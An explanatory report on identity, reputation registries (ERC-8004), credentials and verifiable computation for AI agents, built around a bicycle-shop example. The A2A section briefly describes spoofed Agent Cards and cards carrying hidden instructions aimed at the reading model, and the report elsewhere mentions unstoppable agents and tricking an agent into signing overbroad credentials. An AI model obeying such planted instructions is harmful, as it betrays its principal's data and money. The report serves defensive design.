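# Blockchains and verifiable computation as infrastructure for AI agents: identity, reputation and guardrails

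## What agents need when they deal with strangers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling software tools, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents increasingly deal with other agents whose principals they know nothing about. Researchers and companies have proposed technical infrastructure to make these dealings safer. Some proposals build on blockchains, the shared public ledgers best known from Bitcoin, and on methods for proving what software a distant computer ran. They cover identity, credentials, ratings, payments and enforced limits. Supporters expect them to make agents easier for people to control, but some of the same tools could produce agents that nobody can switch off.

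Even a small purchase shows why dealing with strangers is difficult for an agent. Suppose a bicycle shop owner has a purchasing agent that reorders parts. Before placing the next order, the agent needs to find out from its file of 40,000 past deliveries which suppliers tend to run late. It finds another agent online that advertises data analysis by a named large language model for four dollars a job. Neither the purchasing agent nor the shop owner has dealt with this analysis agent before.

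A purchasing agent needs to know who the other agent is, whether it will still be the same one tomorrow, and whom it acts for. It also needs to know how the other agent has treated earlier customers, and whether it ran the model it advertised or a cheaper one. Finally, it needs to know what the other agent can be prevented from doing, for instance with the shop's file, and who can stop it if something goes wrong. A buyer with a large contract to award would phone a referee and ask a lawyer to read the terms. That is too expensive for a four-dollar purchase, so the agent's checks have to cost cents and run without a person.

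In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) gives a similar list for financial markets. Once software can sign a payment, the other parties need to know who authorised it, what mandate limited it and whether the service was delivered. The work can also involve more than two agents. The analysis agent may rent its model from one firm, keep its money with another and hire a further agent to clean the data. Gong argues that every economically important step must then stay within the principal's mandate.

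An ordinary company could answer most of these questions. A marketplace could register both agents, hold the money, publish ratings and ban cheats, as online marketplaces already do with human sellers. The case for blockchains is therefore strongest where the two sides share no such company, or do not want one to control the market. The size of the benefit is still an open question. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that advocates still have to show, with numbers, what cryptocurrency payments offer agents over centralised alternatives.

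### Keys, ledgers and wallets

Most of these proposals start from a pair of keys, which are two long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the secret key and can give the public key to anybody. Working out the secret key from the public one would take impossibly long. The analysis agent could generate a pair in a fraction of a second and include the public key in its advertisement.

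The agent can use its secret key to compute a digital signature on a message. The signature is a string of characters that depends on both the key and the exact text, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the analysis agent signs "one report, four dollars, by five o'clock" and somebody changes four to forty, the check fails. If the purchasing agent's check passes, the offer came from the holder of the matching secret key, but the signature doesn't reveal who that is.

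A hash is a fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The widely used formula SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Changing one digit in one of the 40,000 delivery rows produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If both agents sign the hash of the delivery file at the start, neither can later claim that the job concerned a different version.

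Allen and colleagues explain a blockchain as a bulletin board, a public log where people can add entries, called transactions, but not remove them. Many computers keep copies and follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the entries. If the purchasing agent tries to pay its last four dollars to two sellers at once, the computers agree on which payment came first and reject the other. Because the board is public by default, the shop would post only the hash of its delivery file and keep the file itself off-chain, meaning anywhere other than the blockchain.

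A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it. One could hold the shop's four dollars, pay them to the analysis agent if a report arrives by five o'clock, and otherwise send them back. No clerk is involved who could steal the money or make a sensible exception. A contract this simple can check whether a file arrived on time, but not whether it contains a competent analysis.

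Money on a blockchain sits in a wallet, an account controlled by either a secret key or a smart contract. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that with a single-key wallet, the key holder has to sign every transaction and the account cannot apply rules of its own. If the shop owner gives the purchasing agent such a key, the agent can spend the whole balance, and so can a thief who copies the key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary web services, where an operator can issue an access key for limited purposes and revoke it. A finalised blockchain payment also cannot be reversed. With a contract-controlled wallet, the owner could instead set a rule, such as a spending limit of ten dollars a day.

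Smart-contract blockchains charge transaction fees to limit the load on the computers that validate them, each of which must repeat every computation. Ethereum, the best-known of these blockchains, measures the work in gas, and the fee is the gas used multiplied by the current gas price. Xia and colleagues report that a simple transfer uses 21,000 gas and setting up a basic contract-controlled wallet uses 381,489, about 18 times as much. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of gas costs one billionth of an ether (Ethereum's currency) and an ether is worth $3,000. The transfer then costs about six cents and the wallet $1.14. At twenty times that gas price, they cost $1.26 and nearly $23, which is too much for a four-dollar job.

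Key pairs, by contrast, are almost free to create, and so are identities that consist only of key pairs. According to Allen and colleagues, one characteristic feature of cryptocurrencies is that people can open accounts and move funds without registering or identifying themselves. This suits software agents, which lack the identity documents a bank would ask for. It also makes Sybil attacks possible, in which one party gains influence by creating many identities that it secretly controls. The operator of a useless analysis agent could generate 500 wallets overnight, use each one to hire the agent, and post a positive review from each. The purchasing agent would find that all 500 reviews have valid signatures.

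The analysis is too heavy to run on a blockchain, where every validating computer would have to repeat it. The analysis agent therefore runs its model on a machine of its choice, where the purchasing agent can't observe it. It could cheat by advertising a large model, running a small one and keeping the difference in cost. Verifiable computation refers to methods that let someone check that a stated program produced a result without trusting whoever ran it. Allen and colleagues write this property as Output = Program(Input). Here the input is the delivery file with the request, the program is the advertised model with its settings, and the output is the report. The analysis agent sends a certificate with the report, and the purchasing agent checks the certificate, ideally with much less computation than the analysis took. The certificate may be a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical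 proof that can keep the model's weights hidden, or a statement signed by a secure enclave, which is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. Alternatively, other parties can run the job again. Xia and colleagues regard verifiable computation as the foundation for everything else that blockchains offer agents, but they accept that reputation or deposits may be enough for low-risk uses, which would often include a four-dollar report.

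### What MCP and A2A leave open

Agents already have common languages. Two open protocols dominate, and neither needs a blockchain.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. In its *Specification* (2025), a program called a server offers data and functions, and the application that runs the agent calls them through a connector called a client. The bicycle shop's agent would use MCP to query the stock database. When it released the current version in July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team reported that developers download the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month.

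The Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes authorisation rules that let a server check whether a client has permission to use it, and the July release tightened them. These rules don't establish whether the other party is honest. Requests and replies normally carry the name and version of the software that sent them, but the MCP documentation warns that the sender fills in these fields, that the protocol does not verify them, and that developers should not rely on them for security decisions. The 2025 specification also tells developers to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. It leaves developers to decide how a server earns that trust, and the maintainers acknowledge that MCP cannot itself enforce its security principles.

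Agent2Agent, or A2A, covers the shop's problem of handing work to another agent. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. The purchasing agent first fetches an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that lists the analysis agent's name, skills and endpoint (the address for sending it work) and explains how to log in. It then sends a message with the request. The analysis agent opens a task, which moves through states such as submitted, working and completed, and finally delivers an artifact, here the report. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the purchasing agent can't see the analysis agent's model, tools, memory or plan, and can't use the protocol to verify the card's claim about which model does the work.

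Attackers can abuse the card. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, a false card copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the endpoint, so that the work and the data go to an impostor. In the other, the card's descriptions contain hidden instructions aimed at the model that reads them. Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card, and a signature exposes any later change to the endpoint. But an impostor can also write a card from scratch and sign it with its own key, and that signature will be valid too. Ghumare notes that signing protects a card's integrity but does not settle identity, so the client must decide separately whether to give work to whoever holds the key.

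A2A also has no standard registry for finding agents, and it leaves payment to other protocols. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes A2A's purpose as answering "which agent can handle this task?" and finds nothing on governance in the protocol's four official example extensions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares MCP and A2A and lists attestation, signed evidence about the software on the other side, as absent from both. An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a standard for public registries of agents, starts from this gap. The gap doesn't mean that MCP or A2A is badly designed, since two firms that already have a contract may need only reliable communication.

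### Steering, and three kinds of assurance

An agent is steerable when the people responsible for it can direct, correct and stop it. In the example, the shop owner is responsible for the purchasing agent, and can tell it to hire only agents with known operators, change that instruction after a bad purchase, or cut off its access to the wallet. The owner has very little power over the analysis agent, which someone else is responsible for. A2A lets a client cancel an unfinished task, but the agent keeps running. An A2A agent can also pause for a person's approval, if it was built to do so.

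Blockchains can help limit what an agent does, but they can also make an agent harder to stop. A spending limit in a smart contract holds even when the purchasing agent makes a mistake or somebody tricks it. It holds because no single party can easily alter or block what happens on the ledger, but this would also protect an agent whose operator had lost control of it. Allen and colleagues name "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency. Gong proposes aiming for "bounded autonomy", which means widening the set of actions that people can safely delegate. On this view, an agent's freedom of action has no value in itself.

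When people argue about whether such infrastructure makes agents trustworthy, they often confuse three claims: that a record is authentic, that a computation ran as stated, and that an agent behaves well.

Signatures and hashes can show that the holder of a certain key posted a certain review and that nobody has changed it since. The review may still be a lie, as with the 500 wallets. Allen and colleagues make the same point about oracles, the components that fetch outside data for a blockchain program. An oracle can show that a report of rain in New York came from a particular website, but not that the report is true.

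Verifiable computation supports the claim about what ran, but here too, much can go wrong even when the certificate is valid. Suppose the delivery file gives dates with the month first and the advertised model reads them with the day first. The certificate correctly shows that this model produced this report from this file, but the report blames the wrong suppliers. Whether a program reflects what the person wanted is a separate problem, according to Allen and colleagues.

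Claiming that the agent behaves well goes further than either of these. It means that the analysis is sound, that the agent kept the shop's file private, and that it will act the same way next week with a different customer. Xia and colleagues observe that engineers can formally verify a simple rule-following bot against its specification, but that current proof systems cannot do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Much of what the shop wants also has no specification, since nobody has written down in full what counts as a fair analysis of late deliveries. The shop therefore has to rely on less conclusive evidence, such as test results, past conduct and the identity of whoever would pay for the damage, and on limits to how much damage the agent can do. This evidence still depends on the other two kinds, because forged ratings are worthless and a model's test results are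 little help in judging an agent that may have been running a different model.

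## Registering, finding and contacting an agent

With A2A, the purchasing agent can hand over work once it has the analysis agent's address, but it has no standard place to look that address up. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard titled "Trustless Agents", adds a public list of agents, stored on a blockchain.

Marco De Rossi of the wallet company MetaMask, Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation and Jordan Ellis of Google published Ethereum's first draft on 13 August 2025. Erik Reppel of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase later became a co-author. The first draft extended A2A. It required every participant, including customers, to register a web domain and a blockchain address, and an agent's A2A card had to be hosted at its domain. The second draft replaced the domain with a transferable token and a link to a file that could be hosted anywhere, and it no longer required customers to register.

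By then, the Ethereum Foundation had set up an AI team under Crapis to make Ethereum the preferred place for agents to coordinate and settle payments. Blockworks' *Ethereum Foundation launches dAI team to steer AI integration* described ERC-8004 as one of the team's near-term priorities. More than 10,000 agents registered on a test network, according to a Crapis announcement reproduced by Live Bitcoin News. The standard went live on 29 January 2026 on Ethereum's mainnet, the network where transactions cost real money. By September it ran on more than twenty networks, although its text was still formally a draft, according to Singh's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026), a guide from the blockchain services company Alchemy.

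ERC-8004 defines three registries, each a smart contract that keeps public records. The Identity Registry lists agents and links to their contact details, the Reputation Registry holds ratings from customers, and the Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work. Quicknode's *The three ERC-8004 registries* (2026) explains that they are separate because different parties write to each. An operator creates an identity once, any customer can add a rating at any time, and only a named checker can answer a request for validation. Separate contracts keep each one's permissions simple enough to audit. Ratings and checks identify an agent by its Identity Registry number, so the agent has to register there first.

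### Registering

To register the analysis agent on Base, a blockchain with much lower fees than Ethereum, its operator sends one transaction to the Identity Registry. The registry's contract mints a token, meaning it creates the token and assigns it to the operator's account. It also gives the token the next free number and writes an entry to a public log that other programs can watch.

The token follows ERC-721, the Ethereum standard behind most non-fungible tokens, or NFTs. Each token is unique and has one owner at a time, and existing wallets and marketplaces can display and transfer it. If the analysis agent receives number 48,210, its full identifier has four parts: the prefix "eip155" for Ethereum-compatible blockchains, Base's chain number 8453, the address of the registry contract, and 48,210. No other agent has the same combination. If the operator also registers the agent on Ethereum,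 it gets another identifier and starts without ratings there.

The token links to a registration file, which the operator can supply at once or later. The file gives the agent's name, a description and a picture, then lists its services. The analysis agent's list might include the web addresses of its A2A card and an MCP server. The file should also repeat the agent's number and registry, so that someone starting from the file can find the token. An optional field states what kinds of evidence the agent offers, such as ratings or attestations from a secure enclave. If the operator omits this field, Ethereum's second draft treats the registration as a directory entry only, with no claim about trust.

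Each registered agent has two blockchain addresses, which can be the same. The owner's address holds the token and can change the link or transfer the agent. The agent wallet is the address the running agent uses to receive payments and sign messages. The contract initially sets it to the owner's address, and changing it requires a signature from the new wallet, which prevents an operator from claiming somebody else's wallet. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), owners typically hold the token with a secure key that is inconvenient for everyday signing, while the running agent signs with the agent wallet. If a thief copies the agent wallet's key, the owner can name a new wallet and keep the agent's number.

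The registry doesn't check the contents of the file, so an impostor could register an agent under a well-known company's name and list that company's web address among its services. An operator can show that it controls a web domain by placing a file containing the agent's number at a fixed path on that domain. Pinata, a file-hosting company, documents how a customer can check for this file. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, offers a similar check in which the owner of a name publishes a record identifying the registry and the agent. ENS instructs software to treat an agent's claim to a name as unverified if the record is missing. Both checks are optional, and a customer that skips them is relying on the operator's unverified claim to the listed domain or name.

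### Finding and messaging

The purchasing agent can't search the registry contract for agents that analyse delivery data, because the descriptions are usually in files stored elsewhere. Companies therefore run search sites that monitor the log for new registrations, fetch each file and build an index. One, 8004scan, opened on the day of the mainnet launch.

Once the purchasing agent has a candidate, it no longer needs the search site. It reads the link to the candidate's registration file from the registry contract, which costs nothing, and fetches the file. After checking that the file lists the same agent number, it follows the A2A entry to the Agent Card, checks the card's signature and sends its request to the address on the card. The two agents then exchange messages over the ordinary internet, without using the blockchain.

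A search site can still hide an agent or rank its own customers higher. But anyone can read the same log and build a competing index, which is rarely possible with a company's private directory.

According to the first draft, only essential data should go on the blockchain, to keep costs down. A link and a hash take much less space than a long description or a transcript of a job. But the Identity Registry doesn't require a hash of the registration file. If the link is an ordinary web address, the operator can edit the file without leaving a trace on the blockchain, and if the server shuts down, the number points to nothing. Quicknode recommends storage systems such as IPFS, where a file's address is computed from its hash. Changing the file then requires a new link, and the log keeps every link the agent has had.

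### Who has registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on the registries. The researchers collected every entry in the Identity and Reputation Registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from each launch in late January or early February to 13 May 2026, and found 173,473 registrations. They also fetched the linked files and recorded transaction costs and payments to registered agents.

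| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

The percentages in the fourth row correspond to roughly 12,000 agents in total, or 7% of all registrations. A purchasing agent that picked an entry at random would usually find no declared way to contact anyone. Operators seldom fill in the missing details later. Of the Ethereum agents that gained a link after registration, 92% did so within a day.

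A declared service may not lead to a working agent. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but its method counts agents whose files declare one. The address could be dead or belong to somebody else. It could also lead to an ordinary website, since web services make up nearly 70% of the declarations on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, MCP and A2A together account for almost half.

The count may also miss some working agents, because the researchers accepted a registration file as valid only if its "type" field exactly matched the identifier in the standard. The typical file shown in Quicknode's guide has no "type" field, so a copy of it would fail the test. A quarter of the agents on Base had a file that the researchers could fetch but classed as non-compliant, and some of those agents may well be in use.

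Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of that chain's total, and more than 13,000 agents appeared on the first day. Xiong and colleagues measure how concentrated ownership is with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every wallet owns the same number of agents and close to 1 when one wallet owns nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.73 on Ethereum and 0.71 on Base, but only 0.13 on BNB Smart Chain.

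These figures don't show how many operators there are. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new tokens on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, so one large registrant may represent thousands of users. The low figure on BNB Smart Chain could mislead in the opposite direction, because one party can open many wallets. Of the agents there with a usable description, 85% use one of two template texts. These agents might come from thousands of customers of the same product or from a few people with thousands of wallets, and the ownership figures don't show which.

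Some ERC-8004 registrations link to older on-chain directories. The agent platform Olas, for example, already numbered its services on a blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found 605 ERC-8004 tokens in an Olas contract, each linked to one of those services. ERC-8004 adds a common format that outside software can read without knowing how Olas organises its records.

The counts are almost seven months old. BNB Smart Chain had settled at around 1,000 new registrations a day during the study, so the total is probably much higher now. The number of registrations alone is a poor guide to how many agents are available for hire.

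### What the identifier does and does not establish

A complete registry entry ties an agent's number to an owner's key and to a link to a file. It may also tie the number to a wallet whose holder has agreed to be listed. A customer can verify these ties on the blockchain. But the owner is identified only by an address, and any company name in the linked file is the operator's own claim unless somebody else vouches for it.

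The registry also doesn't establish which model the agent runs or how it behaves. The second draft acknowledges that the standard cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless. One critic on Ethereum's developer forum objected to the name "Trustless Agents" for this reason and called ERC-8004 "fundamentally a registry for service endpoints". Another developer, who had built payment software on the standard, reported on the forum that a registered identity didn't determine whether an agent was allowed to spend its owner's money, so his team needed separate rules for that.

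Suppose the analysis agent earns 300 good ratings in six months of honest work, and its operator then sells the token to a stranger. The ratings stay with the agent's number, but the buyer can link the number to a new file with the old name and a different service address. A purchasing agent that checks only the number and the ratings would send the delivery file to the stranger. The contract clears the agent wallet during the transfer, so the buyer must register a new one before anyone can verify messages as coming from the agent. According to Quicknode, the designers chose a transferable token because there are legitimate reasons to hand over an agent, such as one company buying another.

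The log does record the transfer and the new link, and Singh advises customers to check for changes of ownership before they rely on an agent's history. This check catches an open sale, but the seller could instead give the buyer the secret key. The token would then stay at the same address, and the contract would not clear the wallet. Under some legitimate arrangements, too, the ownership record doesn't show who controls the agent. Ethereum's ERC-8217 lets a project tie an agent to another token. Whoever owns that token controls the agent, but the ownership record in ERC-8004 never changes. On the platform Brickken, the company is by default the on-chain owner of its users' agents, so its address reveals little about who runs them. A transfer can also be harmless, as when Nookplot passes a new identity to its user.

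A change of model is even harder to detect. The operator could replace the large model it advertises with a cheaper one on the same server without changing the token, owner, wallet, link or file. The change need not be fraudulent. As Singh notes, an ordinary model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so last month's ratings may no longer apply.

In May 2026 the developer Tiago Merlini Ferrão proposed a partial remedy on Ethereum's forum. After each significant action, the agent's software would publish a hash of its declared settings, including the name of its model. If the operator changed the declared model, the hash would change and a customer could notice. But the operator's own software publishes the hash, so a dishonest operator could switch models and keep declaring the old one. Ferrão accepts that an agent could log the right hashes and still take other actions without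 logging them. He presents the method as a minimum, to which operators with suitable hardware could add stronger proof.

### The Validation Registry

The Validation Registry is meant to hold evidence of what an agent actually ran, or an independent opinion of its work. In the second draft, the analysis agent's owner or an authorised operator starts a check by calling the contract with the agent's number, a validator's address, and a link to the material with its hash. For the validator to rerun the job, the material must include the delivery file, so the shop must be willing to share its data with one more party. Only the named validator can respond. It posts a score from 0 to 100, optionally with a label and a link to its evidence, and can update its response later.

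The standard prescribes no validation method. A validator could repeat the job, verify a zero-knowledge proof, check an attestation or give an expert opinion. One company sells opinions on whether an agent's proposed action is sound. In an example it posted on Ethereum's forum, its validator returned a score of 78. The company warned that people could mistake such a score for proof of what software ran, and asked for agreed labels to tell the two apart. The standard also leaves any penalty for a false answer to the validator's own rules.

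Because the agent's side chooses the validator, a dishonest operator could name an accomplice and receive a score of 100. The purchasing agent therefore has to decide which validators to trust, and the contract lets it filter out results from the others. It also has to consider how long a check takes. AgentChain, a service that settles disputes over computation, has been connected to the registry's interface on a test network. It allows at least 24 hours for anyone to challenge a result, which suits an expensive computation better than a four-dollar report due at five o'clock.

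Sources disagree on whether the Validation Registry is live. Quicknode's April 2026 guide states that all three registries operate together on every supported blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found no mainnet deployment of the Validation Registry on the three chains they studied up to May, and Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the identity and reputation contracts. Singh reported in September that the standard's developers had withdrawn the Validation Registry to rework it with specialists in secure enclaves, and that it was not part of the official mainnet release. The Chain.Love team's adaptation of Ethereum's registry code for the Filecoin blockchain also carries a warning that this part of the standard is still under revision. For now, teams that want validation have to arrange it with a particular provider. Singh's example is EigenCloud, which combines ERC-8004 identities with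 its own system for verifiable computation.

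## Credentials that show whom an agent acts for

ERC-8004 doesn't verify an operator's name, so a stranger who wants to know whom an agent acts for needs a statement from someone else. A credential is a statement about an agent or its principal that an issuer signs and others can check.

Many proposals for agent credentials build on two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The first defines decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which are strings such as "did:web:bikeshop.example". Software uses the middle part, here "web", to determine how to find a short file with the holder's public keys. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers generated from cryptographic keys because they are unique worldwide without a central provider. A version tag identifies an agent only partially, since every agent from the same release may share it.

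The second standard defines verifiable credentials. An issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps and presents it, and a verifier checks it. The verifier doesn't have to contact the issuer each time, just as a border officer can check a passport without calling the office that issued it.

### Checking a fifty-dollar credential

Suppose the bicycle shop's company issues its purchasing agent a credential that lets it spend up to $50 on data services until Friday. The credential contains identifiers for the company and the agent, the permission, the expiry time and a position on a revocation list. The company signs all of this together.

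When the purchasing agent orders its four-dollar report, the analysis agent is the verifier. It sends a random number, which the purchasing agent signs with its key to show that the credential was issued to it and not copied from another agent. The analysis agent then looks up the company's public key and checks the signature on the credential. It confirms that the report counts as a data service, that the price is within the limit and that Friday's deadline hasn't passed. Finally, it checks whether the company has revoked the credential.

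The W3C's format for revocation lists is a row of zeros and ones with a position for each credential. The issuer revokes a credential by changing its zero to a one. The list has at least 131,072 positions, and the verifier downloads all of it, so the issuer can't tell which credential the verifier is checking. A verifier that relies on yesterday's copy may accept a credential that the issuer revoked this morning. The issuer could avoid most of this risk by issuing a new credential every hour and letting the old ones expire.

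Even if every check passes, the purchasing agent can overspend by showing the same credential to twenty sellers and buying a $4 report from each, for a total of $80. Preventing this requires a running total across all sellers, kept on the company's server, at a payment provider or in a smart-contract wallet. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves part of the budget before issuing a single-use credential for each transaction.

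The words "data services" are also vague. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that natural language is too ambiguous to be the only control on an agent. They suggest having a language model translate the owner's wishes into a structured list of permitted resources, which the owner corrects and approves. Ordinary software can then enforce the list even if someone tricks the agent.

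The seller must also decide whether the issuing key belongs to a real company. A bank or company register could issue a second credential to confirm this, but the seller then has to trust that issuer, which may be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

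An analysis agent that collects its four dollars in advance has little reason to check any of this. The credential matters more to a seller that gives credit or might be asked for a refund. The shop may also want a credential from the analysis agent's operator before handing over 40,000 delivery records.

### Delegation chains

The purchasing agent may delegate part of its task. Suppose it asks a second agent to have the delivery data cleaned, and signs a credential allowing that agent to spend up to $10, on data cleaning only, until Thursday. The second agent presents this credential to the seller along with the one the company gave the purchasing agent. The seller checks that the agent named in the company's credential signed the second agent's credential, and that the second agent's permission is no broader than the purchasing agent's.

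If the second agent changes $10 to $100, the signature check fails. If a malicious website tricks the purchasing agent into signing a credential for $100, the signature is valid, but the seller can see that the company allowed only $50. If an outsider signs the credential, nothing connects the outsider's key to the company.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that prevent an agent from delegating more permission than it has. It notes that a language model may choose how much permission to delegate. If the first agent can spend $50, the cryptography can guarantee that the second gets no more than that, but the model could still give it $10 when $2 would have been enough.

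If the company revokes the purchasing agent's credential, the second agent also loses its authority, provided sellers check the whole chain. Revocation needs more careful rules when an agent acts for several principals. The survey describes VERA, a system that records authorisations as a graph and can revoke a single link. If the company revoked its authorisation, an agent that also works for a shop could still act for the shop under a separate one.

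*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a corporate form for AI agents in which every action carries a signature. After an unauthorised act, investigators would trace the signing key back through the chain of credentials to the corporation and its human principal, without having to decide whether it was "the same" agent throughout. The trace identifies the key that signed, but a thief may have used that key, or a hidden instruction may have misled the agent. The trace also doesn't establish who is liable. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents and no technical standard that covers delegation from start to finish.

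### Login tokens, payment mandates and agent IDs

Companies already use login standards to delegate access. With OAuth 2.0, a person can let a calendar service read their flight bookings without giving it the airline password. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth by having a login company, called an OpenID provider, confirm who the person is.

South and colleagues extend these standards to agents with three signed files, called tokens. The user's ID token identifies the person, as it does in an ordinary login. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its known limitations. The person signs a delegation token, which contains hashes of the other two and sets out the permission, its expiry and a way to revoke it. A seller that trusts the OpenID provider can check all three tokens and see any limits they state, which it couldn't do if the owner had only written those limits into the agent's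 instructions. In one of the paper's examples, a medical portal gives a text-only agent a patient's full record, including a specialist's video that the agent can't process. A statement of the agent's limits could have led the portal to request human review.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses signed permissions called mandates. In the September 2025 version, an owner who is present signs a cart mandate to approve a particular basket, while an owner who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance that sets conditions for the purchase. According to *Provable Authority*, AP2 returns receipts and ties a mandate to the transaction's contents with a hash, so a seller can't change the price unnoticed.

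A dishonest seller could still submit a genuine mandate twice. *Provable Authority* cites an extension of AP2 that allows each mandate to be used only once, even when several requests arrive together. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes AP2 as of early this year as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation.

Mandates show what an owner approved, but which running copy of an agent acted can also matter. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Two instances of one model can have different users, tools and histories, so a seller may have good reason to block one and serve the other. Chan and colleagues would attach certificates to the ID and, where appropriate, link it to a legally responsible person or company. The ID could also connect sub-agents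 to the agent that created them. But if records of an ID's activity leaked, attackers could learn which agents are worth targeting and which websites they visit.

### Showing that a person is behind an agent

Sometimes a seller only needs to know whether different agents act for different people. Suppose the analysis agent offers each customer one free report, and somebody sends 500 agents to collect 500 reports. A proof-of-personhood system lets each person enrol once and link any number of agents to that enrolment. The seller would see the same code from all 500 agents and give out one report, without learning the person's name. This could also help against fake reviews.

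The best-known system is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. The person's app can then produce a zero-knowledge proof of enrolment and a code that stays the same at one service but differs between services. In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people extend this proof to their agents.

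Enrolling requires people to trust World with an iris scan, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting such data there. People can also rent or sell access to their enrolment. The proof doesn't show what the person is authorized to do. An employee of the bicycle shop can prove they are human without being allowed to spend the shop's money, so South and colleagues propose combining personhood with a delegation token.

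### Privacy against accountability

An agent's credentials can reveal more about a person than ordinary browsing does. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Nobody involved in the sale needs all of that information, but if every service sees the same identifier, the services can combine their records.

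Selective disclosure lets a holder reveal only part of a credential. In a simple version, the issuer signs a list of hashes, one for each claim, and the holder shows only the claims it chooses. The verifier hashes those claims and checks that the results are on the signed list. This hides the other claims, but the holder presents the same signature each time, so two sellers who share their records can tell that they dealt with the same holder.

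A zero-knowledge proof can hide the signature as well. The purchasing agent would prove that it holds a valid, unexpired credential with a limit of at least four dollars, without revealing the exact limit or expiry date. The seller still needs to know who signed the credential, and if the bicycle shop signed it, the shop's public key identifies the shop. To stay anonymous, the shop would need a credential from an issuer with many customers, such as a bank.

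Other details can undo this protection. Each credential has a unique position on an ordinary revocation list, so two sellers who see the same position can link the agent's visits. More elaborate proofs can show that a credential is still valid without revealing its position. But if the agent always pays from the same public blockchain wallet, the payments still link its purchases.

The proof also doesn't determine when an anonymous principal should lose its anonymity. If the purchasing agent defrauds a seller and its credential is perfectly unlinkable, the seller has nobody to pursue. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the principal's identity and disclose it when needed, as internet providers sometimes do in criminal investigations. They leave open who should be able to request a name and on what grounds. They also warn that identity databases can leak, and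 that even the threat of losing anonymity can deter whistleblowers. These risks might be worth taking for a large loan, but hardly for a four-dollar purchase paid in advance.

### Which parts need a blockchain

Issuing a credential requires a secret key, and checking it requires the matching public key and a current revocation list. Neither step needs a blockchain, though one could help with the records that verifiers look up.

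The bicycle shop could publish its public key on its website, which is how "did:web" identifiers work. Another type of DID contains the key and requires no lookup, but the holder can't replace a stolen key without changing the identifier. If the shop records its key on a blockchain, it can replace the key and keep the identifier, and the record survives if the shop's web host closes. The history also shows which key was valid on the day of a disputed sale. Public logs already do something similar for website certificates without a blockchain. Log operators can only add entries, and the logs help companies detect certificates issued in their name.

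A revocation list on a blockchain would give every seller the same version and show when each change took effect, which could settle a dispute over whether the shop cancelled a credential before or after a purchase. A signed list on a web server is cheaper and is enough if sellers trust the issuer to maintain it. South and colleagues also caution that verifiable credentials are harder to run at scale if every check has to contact a ledger.

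*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) goes much further, proposing a global blockchain registry of agents with non-transferable tokens. These tokens would prevent the open sales that ERC-8004 permits, but a holder could still give someone else the secret key. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no working registry.

The argument for using ordinary web technology is that most of it already exists. The certificate behind a browser's padlock connects a public key to a web domain, so a seller could check that a credential came from the holder of the shop's domain. OAuth and OpenID Connect have well-tested software for renewing and revoking access. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, recommends building on these standards. It warns that many people give agents their own passwords, which may leave a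 service unable to tell the agent from its owner. Even Spruce Systems (2026), which sells digital credentials, told NIST that the organisation that owns an agent should manage its keys centrally.

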